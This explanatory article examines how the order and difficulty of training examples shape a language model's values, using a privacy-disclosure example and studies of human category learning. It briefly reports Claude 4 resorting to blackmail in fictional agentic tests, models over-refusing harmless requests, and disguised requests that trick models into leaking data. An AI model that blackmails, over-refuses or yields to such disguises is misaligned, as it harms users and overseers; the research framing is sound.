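# Clear cases or hard cases first: how the order and mix of examples shape a model's values

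## Teaching a value through examples

Developers want language models to hold values such as honesty and respect for privacy. They write some of these values down as principles, but they do much of the teaching through examples, each of which pairs a situation with the answer or judgement they want. *Value training* means any training meant to shape what a model treats as right, acceptable or worth doing.

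Whoever prepares the examples must decide how many should be difficult and when to present those. A planned order, usually from easy to hard, is called a *curriculum*. Psychologists have long studied the same choice in human learners, mostly with categories far simpler than a value, such as speech sounds or line lengths. How much of their advice applies to values depends on how closely learning a value resembles learning a category.

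### Four requests

An assistant that holds records about many people might have to learn when to share someone's information. For example, a caller wants the phone number of a public office to reach an official there. A man wants the new address of a woman who moved because he had threatened her. Someone at work asks why a colleague is on sick leave. The worried parents of an adult patient ask for her diagnosis.

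The assistant must sort requests into two *categories*, those it should answer and those it should decline. The line between them is the *category boundary*. A *relevant feature* is a property that determines which side a request falls on, unlike properties such as the caller's spelling, which vary without affecting the category.

Privacy has a workable list of relevant features. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, tied privacy to the norms of particular contexts, so the same disclosure can be proper in one setting and wrong in another. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, work with five features: who sends the information, whom it concerns, who receives it, what type it is, and under what condition it is shared. In their example, an online shop's delivery team may have a buyer's home address after checkout, but its marketing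 team may not, even though the purchase is real and requires an address.

The phone number and the threatened woman's address are *clear cases* because they lie far from the boundary and informed people agree on them. The sick leave is a *borderline case* because a small change in the facts would change the verdict. The assistant should answer if the person asking processes sick pay and needs the reason, but not if he is a curious teammate. The diagnosis is a *disputed case* because people will still disagree when they know everything about the family: some will put the patient's control over her own records first, and others will side with the parents.

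A *hard case* is one that a learner tends to get wrong, for whatever reason. Borderline and disputed cases are two kinds of hard case. Ebead and colleagues had one language model play a person with private information and another play someone trying to get it. In their baseline runs, the holder never gave the information to someone who had no claim to it when the conversation also did not call for it, and always gave it to the rightful recipient. Leaks were most common when a real process needed the information but the wrong person was asking, as with the marketing team. A holder that always withholds would be scored right on all three kinds of improper request and wrong on every proper one. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called *over-refusal*, and examples from only one side of the boundary do nothing to prevent it.

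### Where the first examples should lie

Suppose requests could be placed on a line from 0 (obviously withhold) to 1 (obviously share), with the boundary somewhere in between. Examples at the ends give almost no information about where the boundary is. *A Computational Teaching Theory*, a set of lecture slides, compares three learners on this task. A learner that receives n random labelled examples has an error of about 1/n. One that picks its own questions can halve the uncertain stretch with each question, so its error after n questions is about 1/2ⁿ. A learner with a teacher who knows the answer needs only two examples, one on each side of the boundary and as close to it as possible.

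*Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) reaches the same result for a learner that updates probabilities over possible boundaries. If similar items take more effort to tell apart, the teacher should instead minimise log ε + k/ε, where ε is the distance between the two examples and k sets how much effort their closeness adds. The minimum is at ε = k, so the best examples are further from the boundary when the learner has more trouble with fine distinctions.

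People tend to start teaching with clear examples rather than borderline ones. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 participants to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Participants first ranked photographs of objects by how graspable they were, then showed the robot as few as they thought necessary. Twenty began with the most graspable object and six with the least. Nobody began in or near the ambiguous region of the ranking. Most said afterwards that they had wanted to start with clear examples.

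The robot was not in fact learning anything, so the experiment tells us about teachers' habits and nothing about whether the habit works. Khan and colleagues do offer a reason why it might. Real objects have many features, and a newcomer does not know which one counts. In their model each object has d features running from 0 to 1, only the first of which matters, with its boundary at 1/2. The learner attends to one feature at a time and picks at random among the rules that fit the examples so far. Let the positive example have the value a on the relevant feature and the negative example the value b. The surviving rules are all thresholds between b and a on that feature, plus all thresholds between the two examples on every irrelevant feature. Rules of the latter sort do no better than chance. If c is the total width of the gaps on the irrelevant features, the expected error is

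[(1/2 − b)² + (a − 1/2)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)],

which is smallest when a = (√(c² + 2c) − c + 1)/2 and b = 1 − a.

With no irrelevant features, c is 0 and a is 1/2, so the best first pair lies at the boundary. With ten features, c averages 3 and the best first pair lies at 0.94 and 0.06; with a hundred, it lies at 0.99 and 0.01. Moving the examples apart makes the learner less precise about the right feature but more likely to use it. As examples accumulate, the irrelevant features soon stop lining up with the labels, so c shrinks and the best pairs move inward. For ten features, using the expected c in the formula gives an a of roughly 0.82 for the second pair, 0.70 for the third and 0.61 for the fourth. This curriculum follows from the aim of making as few errors as possible at every step.

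By the same formula, even a beginner should start at the boundary if the teacher can match the two examples on every irrelevant feature, because c, which measures how much they differ on those features, is then zero. People seem to do something like this when they teach explicit rules. In *Pedagogical learning (2017)*, participants taught rules about strings of characters and often made a negative example by lightly editing a positive one, such as by shortening the valid zip code 12345 to the invalid 1234. For the assistant, the matching pair would be two identical questions about the colleague's sick leave, one from the person who processes sick pay and one from the teammate.

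This suggests looking at whether the learner already knows which features matter. It does not show that a neural network behaves like a learner who considers one feature at a time, or that people learn better when clear examples come first. *When does fading enhance perceptual category learning?* (Pashler and Mozer, 2012) reports seven experiments on the second question.

### What an example is in each kind of training

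In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Value training mostly comes afterwards, and "example" means something different in each of its common forms.

Developers can train a model on documents that discuss the values they want it to have, or on stories in which an AI acts on those values. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic does this with synthetic texts about the "constitution" that sets out the intended character of its Claude models. They found that the model learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same material rewritten as conversations. Such texts also affect what a model learns from later examples. In experiments by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), reported in *Model Spec Midtraining*, two models given identical fine-tuning ended up with different values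 because they had first been trained on documents about different specifications.

In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. Each example pairs a request with one good reply, such as the man's question about the address followed by a refusal.

A *preference pair* consists of two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Developers can use these pairs to train a separate model that scores answers, or they can train the original model on the pairs directly, which is called *direct preference optimization* (DPO). With preference pairs, either the prompt or the choice between answers can be difficult. The request for the address is a clear case, but choosing between two polite refusals of it may be hard.

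In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The developers choose the requests and the scoring, but the answers depend on what the model can already do. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a real case similar to the invented assistant. It reports that RL on about 700 synthetic examples, with rewards built around contextual integrity, substantially reduced improper disclosure while the model remained useful. With so few examples, the choice of each one could matter a good deal.

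### How far a value resembles a category

Sorting acts into acceptable and unacceptable is a category task, and models can learn a fair amount of it from labelled cases. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Delphi on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, collected mainly from educated white Americans. Delphi matched the human label for 92.8% of unseen situations from the same collection, compared with 60.2% to 79.5% for general-purpose models of the time. With a thousandth of the training examples, it matched 86.9%. Its labels also changed with context. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

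The mix of examples affected accuracy even here. Training on both bare acts ("speaking") and acts in context ("speaking loudly in a library") gave 89.7% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for bare acts alone, even though the mixed set was one-seventh the size. This is only indirect evidence about hard cases, because an act in context isn't necessarily borderline.

Jiang and colleagues saw the weaker scores of the general-purpose models as a reason to teach morality explicitly. A more recent paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026), weakens that argument. It used an algorithm that looks for a coherent set of labels, without human supervision, to get moral judgements from models that had only been pretrained. These judgements scored higher than those of ordinary pretrained models and chatbots on Delphi's own collection, and fine-tuning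 on the algorithm's labels worked at least as well as fine-tuning on human labels. If pretrained models already have the category in some form, examples may serve mostly to point to it, and a few clear ones might be enough. The experiment did not vary the order of examples, so this is a guess about order.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*. They argue that models trained on labelled situations do well on a new case only when it resembles a training case in wording and meaning, whereas morally similar situations often look nothing alike. In their data, throwing a child out of his own birthday party and hiding a marijuana habit from one's mother are both labelled as subversion of authority. When they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to assign these labels, it learned the training cases almost perfectly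 but did much worse on new ones. Raising the number of examples from 1,000 to 210,000 brought no improvement on one dataset and little on another, while the same model kept getting better at telling positive from negative film reviews.

They also show that two larger models' predictions on a new case lean towards the labels of similar training cases. This second result proves less than it seems to, because a learner with an excellent grasp of morality would do the same if it judged the right cases to be similar. BERT is also a poor guide to current models. Still, the worry justifies requiring a *held-out test* with cases unlike those used in training. Delphi's 92.8% does not come from such a test.

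What a model treats as similar therefore matters a great deal, and Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) studied this directly in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They gave each simple learning agent a fixed table of similarities between 50 morally charged actions, taken from one of a range of language models, and rewarded its choices according to people's moral ratings. The agents practised on 25 actions and then faced the other 25 without further feedback. Agents whose tables matched human similarity judgements more closely chose fewer bad actions while learning and did better on the new ones. Errors in the similarities between new and practised actions hurt performance more than errors in the similarities among practised actions. The pattern held for most of the ten values tested, which included honesty and fairness.

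The set-up is small, with one score per action and raters drawn from English-speaking internet users in the United States. When Wynn and colleagues let nine large language models choose the actions, the models made almost no bad choices, and the correlation between human-like similarity and reward fell to 0.1. The result is still a warning for value training, because a case that people place near the boundary between categories may lie well inside one of them in the model's representation.

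Other parts of having a value, such as weighing two goods against each other, fit the category picture badly. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) objects to representing human values as a single scale of utility because this flattens their hierarchical structure. A bare label flattens it further. Suppose the developers settle the parents' request by marking it "withhold". The assistant cannot tell from the label whether the parents' worry was given no weight or was outweighed. The difference will matter when the patient is unconscious and someone has to make decisions for her.

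Judging a situation correctly is a different skill from acting on that judgment. In one conversation that Ebead and colleagues simulated, a swindler posing as an immigration officer asks a woman for her Social Security number. She wants to verify his identity through official channels, and his first excuses do not satisfy her. But she hands over the number after he makes it a condition of any further help and tells her that waiting could put her immigration status at risk. Kutasov and colleagues describe a similar gap in Claude 4, which sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests where it worked as an agent with tools. They attribute this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat conversations. That training had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but it did not reliably carry over once the model could act.

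## Measuring how hard an example is

Developers who want to present examples from easy to hard must first decide which ones are easy, and researchers don't agree on how. Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP*, reviewed 107 curricula for language data from 90 papers. They found difficulty measures as different as a sentence's length and a model's error on it. Some measures describe what is difficult for people, and others what is difficult for a particular model. In some papers, faulty or off-topic data counted as hard, which turns a curriculum into a way of cleaning the data.

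### Reasons an example can be hard

The teammate's question about sick leave is hard because it lies near the boundary. Training can resolve this kind of difficulty, for instance with pairs of requests that differ only in the one fact that decides the verdict, but it can't make the boundary sharper than the developers' own idea of it.

Irrelevant features can also hide the relevant one. Suppose the teammate's question comes at the end of a long message about a broken printer and the new payroll software. The mention of payroll might lead the assistant to treat him as someone who processes sick pay. Training can fix this if such details vary independently of the verdict across the examples.

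A user can do the same thing on purpose by disguising a harmful request. The man who threatened the woman might claim to be her brother and ask where to forward her post. Training helps here too, but training only on disguised harmful requests is not enough. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) trained two models this way, and the models then refused most harmless requests written in the same style. If nothing in the conversation reveals the man's lie, training won't help the assistant detect it. The assistant then needs a way to check who he is, or a rule against giving out such addresses at all.

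People will keep disagreeing about the parents' request for the diagnosis, so training can't lead the assistant to a verdict that all informed people share. It can teach the assistant how people's opinions differ, or what the developers have decided to do about it.

The diagnosis also involves a conflict between two values, but people don't always disagree when values conflict. If a paramedic asks about an unconscious patient's allergies, privacy conflicts with safety, but nearly everyone would answer. Training can resolve a conflict like this because people agree on which value should take priority.

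Some examples are too hard for a model to learn much from, and which ones are too hard depends on the model. If a request turns on a clause in an employment contract that the model can't follow, training on more such requests will do little for it. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) ranked preference pairs by difficulty and trained models of different sizes on them, beginning with the easiest. A model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) performed best after 64% of the pairs, and one with 14 billion after 81%.

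An example may also look hard only because someone labelled it wrongly. The remedy is to correct the label.

### Similarity to the rival category

In *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images* (2018), Roads, Xu and colleagues wanted to order photographs of skin marks by difficulty for people learning to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. Researchers usually get difficulty scores by training novices and recording their errors, or by asking experts to rank the images. Both methods take time, and scores based on novices' errors may no longer hold once new images are added. Roads and colleagues instead worked out difficulty from the similarity between images, which untrained people can judge in a short session.

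They had 237 images, 120 of melanomas and 117 of benign marks. Each of 112 online raters saw 27 screens, for a total of 3,024. A screen showed one image surrounded by eight others, and the rater picked the two that looked most like it. An algorithm then gave every image a position in a three-dimensional space, choosing the positions that best predicted the raters' picks. The similarity s of two images falls exponentially with the distance between them. The *Ease* of an image i is

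Ease(i) = S_own(i) / [S_own(i) + S_rival(i)],

where S_own(i) adds up the similarity of i to every other image in its own category, and S_rival(i) does the same for the images in the rival category. An image that resembles both equally has an Ease of 0.5, and one that looks more like the rival category scores lower. For this step, Roads and colleagues reweighted the dimensions of the space as an ideal expert would, so that those useful for diagnosis counted most.

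They then trained 62 students without medical training, 31 on each of two schedules. They used images of 48 melanomas and 48 benign marks, split into thirds by Ease. The easy third averaged 0.72 in both categories. The hard third averaged 0.49 for melanomas and 0.43 for benign marks, so the hard benign marks looked, on average, more like melanomas than like benign ones. One group worked through the easy images four times, then the medium ones four times, then the hard ones four times. The other group reversed this order. Every student gave 384 answers and learned after each whether it was correct. As a test, the students classified 48 other images before training, straight after it and two weeks later.

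Both groups improved a great deal, and the test straight after training showed no reliable difference between them. Midway through training, when both groups were working on the same medium images, the easy-first group did better by 1.15 standard deviations. Two weeks after training, 52 students took the test again, and overall the two groups had forgotten about the same amount. The easy-first group had lost less on the easy images (by 0.62 standard deviations) and the medium ones (by 0.77). It had lost more on the hard images, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

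This is weak support for starting with easy examples. Easy images prepared students better for medium ones than hard images did, but the hard-first group caught up by the end. The advantage in memory appeared only when Roads and colleagues split the test by difficulty. They had planned the study to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller one. No group saw the images in random order, so the experiment can't show whether either schedule beats a random one.

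The Ease values themselves did better. Their correlation with students' accuracy on the test images was 0.15 before training, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.66 afterwards. This is a slight problem for a curriculum, because Ease mostly predicts what a trained person finds hard, but the order has to suit a beginner.

To use Ease for requests to an assistant, developers would need similarity judgements about requests. These are cheap to collect, and developers can keep using old ones when they add new requests. Getting the judgements from a language model would be cheaper, but Wynn and colleagues found that models differ in how closely their judgements match people's. Ease is best at finding examples near the boundary. It misses examples whose labels people dispute, because the calculation treats every label as correct. It also misses examples that are beyond the ability of the model being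 trained, because the calculation doesn't use that model.

### Disagreement among annotators

If several people label each example, their disagreement can serve as a measure of difficulty. A common form is *entropy*,

H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c,

where p_c is the share of annotators who chose verdict c. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when two verdicts split the annotators evenly. The cost is several labels for every example, and a precise score takes more than three or four. High entropy can mean a real dispute, but careless annotators or a vaguely worded request produce it too. Entropy misses examples that are obvious to people and hard for a model.

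Two datasets from 2020 show opposite ways of treating disagreement. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) kept only clear-cut cases in ETHICS, the collection of more than 130,000 examples introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. "I broke into a building" is labelled wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. For most categories, five people relabelled each example, and it stayed in only if at least four agreed. Longer stories came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and each needed at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

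Clear cases were not always easy for the models of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues built a harder test from the examples on which two small models had the highest loss. The language model BERT-base got 86.5% of everyday moral judgements right on the ordinary test and 48.7% on the harder one, slightly worse than guessing. The ordinary test had gone through an extra check for agreement, so doubtful labels may explain part of the gap.

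They also collected about 1,000 stories on which the forum had split roughly evenly. A model whose uncertainty tracked human disagreement should have been less sure about these than about the clear ones. In pairs with one story of each kind, the three models they tested were less sure about the disputed story only 56% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, drew on the same forum but kept the disagreements. Their 32,766 anecdotes come with 626,714 judgements about who was in the wrong, stored as counts rather than as majority verdicts. They estimated that a predictor that knew exactly how opinion divided on each anecdote, but had to name one verdict, would score about 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their best model scored about 0.31. Better training could in principle raise the score from 0.31 to 0.71, but the remaining gap to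 1 comes from people's disagreement. The 0.71 estimate depends on a statistical model of how opinions vary, since half the anecdotes had eight judgements or fewer.

Lourie and colleagues also noticed that a prediction of 50% can mean either that people are almost certain to split evenly or that they will probably agree, but the model can't predict on which answer. They had the model output a range of likely vote shares instead, which separates the two cases. The difference matters for a curriculum because more examples can reduce the model's uncertainty but not the disagreement among people.

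In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the Scruples vote shares, which moved the models' predictions closer to people's. But on the short dilemmas in the dataset, two of the three still had an average loss of about 0.70, no better than the 0.69 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

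### Margins and losses

For preference pairs, the usual measure is the *reward margin*,

m = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l),

where x is the prompt, y_w the answer marked as better, y_l the other answer, and r a score. A small margin means a hard pair. The cost depends on where the scores come from. Many datasets already contain ratings for each answer, and then the margin is free, as Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, point out. In the two popular datasets they examined, about half the pairs differed by less than one rating point. Where there are no ratings, a separate reward model can supply the scores.

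Developers can also train a language model on some preference pairs and then compute an *implicit reward* for each answer, log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], where π_ref is the probability of the answer before that training and π_θ the probability after it. The reward is high if training made the answer much more likely. This method requires at least one preliminary training run, though a small model may be enough. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in implicit reward between the two answers in a pair, and found that models with 1 and 3 billion parameters gave closely matching results.

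Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between implicit and external margins on the same pairs, and some pairs with a high implicit margin had a strongly negative external one. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* gives an example in which the label was wrong.

That 2025 paper reports an example in which the dataset marked the wrong answer as better, but the correct answer had the higher implicit reward (−3.4 versus −8.9), so the model's own score was more accurate than the dataset's label in this case.

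Every kind of margin compares two answers and doesn't measure how hard the request is. Two polite refusals of the man who wants the address may score almost the same, even though his request is a clear case. A margin also doesn't show how much people disagree, because a reward model gives one number whether they agree or not.

A model's *loss* on an example is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. For preference pairs, Gao and colleagues used

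loss = −log σ(βm), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where m is the implicit margin and β a constant. This loss therefore ranks pairs exactly as the implicit margin does. They computed it with models that had not trained on the pair in question, which meant training six extra models, each on half the data. The effort bought a fairly stable measure. In 40 runs with four different models, 300 test pairs became learnable in much the same order, and a pair's average loss correlated at about 0.93 with how late in training the models learned it.

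The loss doesn't reveal why an example is hard. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, got more information from a single training run by recording the probability p_e of the correct label after each of E passes through the data. They computed two numbers for each example:

confidence μ = (1/E) Σ p_e

variability = √[(1/E) Σ (p_e − μ)²]

High variability means that the model's prediction keeps changing during training. Low confidence with low variability means that the model almost never predicts the given label, and many of these examples turned out to be mislabeled. In one, Jason was deep in debt and Joel was not, but the label named Joel as the one who had managed his fortune poorly.

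Gao and colleagues doubt that wrong labels explain most of the hard pairs. They reversed the labels of the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, and the results did not improve. But they ran this check on the cleaner of their two datasets, and reversing every label in a group makes the correct labels wrong as well as fixing the wrong ones. The check could therefore have missed a smaller share of errors.

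### How often the model fails

The most direct measure is to let the model answer and count its failures. Gupta and colleagues define the *harmful rate* of a prompt as

hr = (number of answers judged harmful) / K,

where K is the number of answers they sample. They drew 64 answers to each of 5,000 disguised harmful prompts and had three other models judge every answer, with the majority deciding. For each model they wanted to train, that comes to 320,000 answers and 960,000 judgements.

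Gupta and colleagues found that the larger of their two models never gave a harmful answer to 2,607 of the prompts and always gave one to 5. They excluded both groups because the first had no failures to correct and the second had no good answers to imitate. A prompt that scores 0 may still draw a harmful answer occasionally. If it does so once in a hundred attempts on average, there is about a 53% chance that 64 attempts will produce none.

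This measure can pick up both disguised requests and limits in the model's ability, because both lead to failures. Like any test made up only of improper requests, it can't detect over-refusal, so Gupta and colleagues had to separately count refusals of harmless requests that resemble improper ones. Scores for disputed cases depend on which answers the judging models favor, and all the scores go out of date as the model being trained learns.

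### Four requests, three rankings

*Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage, ESANN 2026) compared several kinds of difficulty measures on one dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers trained three small language models on this task, ten times each, and tracked 3,647 examples.

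Properties of the text, such as length, rare words and readability, were almost unrelated to annotator disagreement (correlations of at most 0.10) or to the models' learning difficulty (at most 0.05). Disagreement correlated modestly with difficulty for the models, at −0.30 with their confidence and 0.24 with their average loss. The true relation is probably somewhat stronger, because each example had only four labels, which makes entropy a coarse measure of disagreement. The task did not involve values, but the results give developers little reason to treat short requests as easy.

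The four requests to the assistant show how such disagreements arise. Suppose the sick-leave question comes from the teammate, and the man who wants the address claims to be the woman's brother, but earlier messages reveal who he is. The developers have labelled the diagnosis "withhold". Ten annotators who know all the facts judge each request, and the assistant answers each one 64 times. An answer is wrong if it discloses something it shouldn't or refuses unnecessarily. The numbers in the table are invented.

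| Request | Ease (low = hard) | Annotator entropy (high = hard) | Share of wrong answers (high = hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number of a public office | 0.90 | 0.00 (10 to 0) | 0.09 (6 of 64) |
| Threatened woman's address | 0.75 | 0.00 (10 to 0) | 0.41 (26 of 64) |
| Colleague's sick leave | 0.48 | 0.47 (9 to 1) | 0.22 (14 of 64) |
| Adult patient's diagnosis | 0.62 | 1.00 (5 to 5) | 0.02 (1 of 64) |

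The sick leave request is the hardest by Ease, because it closely resembles proper questions from people who process sick pay. The diagnosis request is the hardest by entropy. The address request is the hardest when difficulty is measured by the assistant's own failures, because the assistant often falls for the disguise.

The diagnosis is the hardest of the four requests by entropy but the easiest by failures, because the assistant has learned to withhold medical details, which happens to match the label. A curriculum based on failures alone would present the diagnosis first, as if it were the clearest case. Developers can avoid this by checking whether annotators agree before ranking examples by the model's performance.

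## Choosing the first examples: what experiments on people show

Once developers have ranked their examples by difficulty, they have to decide whether to start with the easy ones or the hard ones. The oldest evidence comes from animals. *Benefits of fading in perceptual learning are driven by more than dimensional attention* (Wisniewski, Radell and colleagues, 2017) describes a 1952 experiment in which the psychologist D. H. Lawrence taught rats to tell apart two similar levels of brightness. Rats that began with 30 trials on an easy pair did better than rats that practised the hard pair throughout. Psychologists use the term *transfer along a continuum* for cases where practice on an easy version of a distinction helps with a harder version. *Initial training with difficult items does not facilitate category learning* (Edmunds, Wills and Milton, 2017) reports that researchers have since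 found the effect in people learning to sort faces, mammograms and birdsong.

Lawrence thought the easy pair drew the rats' attention to the relevant feature. Edmunds and colleagues describe a later experiment that supports him. In 1970 Mackintosh and Little taught pigeons an easy distinction, then swapped the correct responses before teaching them the hard one. The pigeons still benefited from the easy start. They had probably learned what to look at. The benefit can't have come from a habit of responding, because the old habit now produced mistakes.

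### When an easy start helps

A teacher can often tell a person, but not a rat, what to look for. Pashler and Mozer studied when an easy start helps ordinary adults. In each of seven experiments, students sorted items into two categories for 480 trials and learned after every answer whether it was right. They then took a 160-trial test without this feedback. A hard-only group practised the fine distinction the test required, while an easy-first group began with an exaggerated version of it. In six of the experiments, a program narrowed the difference after three correct answers in a row and widened it after a mistake.

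| Experiment | What the students sorted | Did they know the relevant feature? | Lead of the easy-first group on the test (percentage points) | Could chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tones by duration | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | Lines by length | Yes | −3 | Yes |
| 3 | Lines by length, fixed timetable | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | Cartoon demons by horn height | No | 20 | No |
| 5 | The same, with a larger difference | No | 31 | No |
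| 6 | As in 4, with an explanation halfway | From halfway on | −6 | Yes |
| 7 | Demons by colour saturation | Only that colour mattered | 10 | No |

In the first experiment, the students judged whether a tone was longer or shorter than half a second. The test tones lasted 470 or 530 milliseconds, and the easy-first group started with tones of 400 and 600 milliseconds. The easy-first group scored 67.8% on the test, and the hard-only group scored 66.1%. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 points in favour of hard-only training to 6.0 points in favour of an easy start.

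Lines of 96 and 104 pixels gave much the same result. Pashler and Mozer suspected that the adaptive program might have caused this, because the average easy-first learner never practised at the test's difficulty. So in the third experiment they narrowed the difference on a fixed schedule that ended at that difficulty. The groups still finished about a point apart.

The fourth experiment hid the same difference in length among other differences. Students sorted cartoon demons into "Old World" and "New World" kinds, and only the height of the horns distinguished the two. Eye size, the brightness of the head and the presence of a nose varied at random, and nobody told the students which feature mattered. After 480 demons, the easy-first group scored 69.0%, while the hard-only group scored 49.0%, no better than guessing.

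A lead over people who have learned nothing is hard to interpret, so Pashler and Mozer made the test difference two and a half times as large. Students trained only on hard examples now learned something and reached 67.1%, while the easy-first group reached 97.8%.

If easy examples help because they reveal the relevant feature, naming that feature should remove their advantage. In their sixth experiment, Pashler and Mozer returned to the smaller difference and told everyone halfway through training that only horn height mattered. Both groups improved immediately. The hard-only group finished at 75.1% and the easy-first group at 69.5%, a difference that chance could explain. Telling people which feature mattered had made the easy examples unnecessary. Developers can also tell a language model which feature matters, but the model may not use that information as the students did.

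In the last experiment the categories differed in a feature that is hard to name, saturation (roughly how vivid a colour is), while hue and brightness varied. Pashler and Mozer told the students only that the difference had something to do with colour. The easy-first group scored 60.9% and the hard-only group 51.0%. But the easy-first group's accuracy fell from 68.2% in the first quarter of the test to 57.1% in the last, so once nobody was correcting them, these students lost much of what they had learned.

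In a follow-up that complicates this explanation, Pashler and Mozer kept hue and brightness constant, so no irrelevant variation could hide the saturation. The hard-only group still learned almost nothing, and the easy start still helped, though apparently by less. Perhaps a colour can be described in so many ways that learners can search among the descriptions even when only one thing changes.

### What the comparison leaves open

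The hard-only groups never saw a clear case, so the 31-point lead in the fifth experiment could come from the order of the examples or just from including some easy ones. A developer who already plans to include clear cases needs a comparison between different orders of the same examples to know whether the clear ones should come first. The melanoma study made one such comparison and found no reliable difference immediately after training.

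In an earlier study with better controls, Wisniewski and colleagues taught people to distinguish birdsongs by their speed, using four schedules: easy to hard, hard to easy, random order, and hard throughout. People did best going from easy to hard and worst going from hard to easy. The random group also heard easy songs but did not do as well as the easy-to-hard group. This suggests that order itself can matter, at least for fine distinctions between sounds.

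Pashler and Mozer thought a blend might work best, though they did not test it. Learners would spend most of their time on difficult examples, with an exaggerated one now and then to bring their attention back to the relevant feature.

The reason an example is easy also matters. Pashler and Mozer describe a different technique, also called fading, in which the teacher adds an irrelevant cue and then removes it. For example, a teacher might print one of two unfamiliar letters in red and the other in green, then slowly remove the colours. In a careful study with pigeons, the technique worked less well than trial and error, probably because a learner who can rely on the colour doesn't need to study the shape.

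Developers could make the same mistake without noticing. Suppose that in their clear cases, everyone with a bad reason for asking is also rude. The assistant can then sort these requests perfectly by tone and learn nothing about who is entitled to what. These cases should be clear because of the person's entitlement, which is the feature the assistant is meant to learn.

Finally, none of Pashler and Mozer's students had to unlearn anything. Japanese speakers learning to tell the English *r* from *l* have to unlearn a lifelong habit of hearing both as one sound. Pashler and Mozer report that in one study of such learners, adaptive training helped somewhat more than practice at a fixed difficulty, but three days of fixed practice also taught people a good deal. A pretrained model may be closer to these learners than to students learning a category that is new to them.

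### Why the first pair should lie far apart

The model by Khan and colleagues gives a reason why an easy start helps only when the relevant feature is hidden. In a simplified version, suppose each request to the assistant has ten features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and only one is relevant, say the strength of the asker's claim to the information. The developers show the assistant one request it should answer and one it should decline.

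On each feature, the thresholds still possible are those between the two requests. We assume the learner divides its belief among the features in proportion to the gap between the requests on each one. On an irrelevant feature, the two requests fall at random. Two random points divide a line of length 1 into three parts of equal average length, so the average gap is 1/3, and the gaps on the nine irrelevant features add up to 3 on average.

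If the two requests lie at the extremes of the relevant feature, its gap is 1, and the share of belief on it is

1 / (1 + 3) = 25%.

If they lie 0.02 apart, on either side of the boundary, the share is

0.02 / (0.02 + 3) ≈ 0.7%.

A learner with no preference would have given each feature 10% before it saw any examples, so the close pair leaves it further from the right feature than when it started.

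For simplicity, the calculation uses average gaps. If the gaps vary as they would in practice, the first share rises slightly, to about 26%, and the second stays at 0.7%. The average gap of 1/3 and the total of 3 match the figures in the paper. Khan and colleagues' learner picks one of the surviving rules at random instead of dividing its belief among them, so the shares are its chances of picking a rule about the right feature.

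Their best first pair, at 0.94 and 0.06, lies slightly inside the extremes because it minimises expected errors rather than maximising this share. By their formula, the expected error is 43.6% for that pair, 43.8% for a pair at the extremes and 49.7% for a pair 0.02 apart, so even the best first pair leaves the learner only a little better than guessing.

If the learner already knows which feature matters, the result reverses. A pair at the extremes leaves an expected error of 25%, while the close pair reduces it to 0.5%. Pashler and Mozer's hard-only groups should therefore have done best in the first three experiments, but they didn't, probably because those students had little to learn about where the boundary was. They had trouble hearing or seeing which side of it an item fell on, whereas the learner in the model perceives everything exactly.

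### How people choose when they teach

Khan and colleagues developed the model to explain how their volunteers taught a robot. Most of the volunteers had begun with the clearest objects. The robot only looked towards movement in the room, so it gave no sign of understanding. Volunteers showed it about eight cards on average.

Fourteen of the 31 volunteers alternated between the two categories and mostly worked inwards from the extremes, as the model recommends. Another fourteen went along the scale from one end towards the other, which the model doesn't explain. The remaining three, all from the group that was free to explain things in ordinary language, showed only graspable objects and told the robot why each one was graspable. They may have felt that the explanation made negative examples unnecessary.

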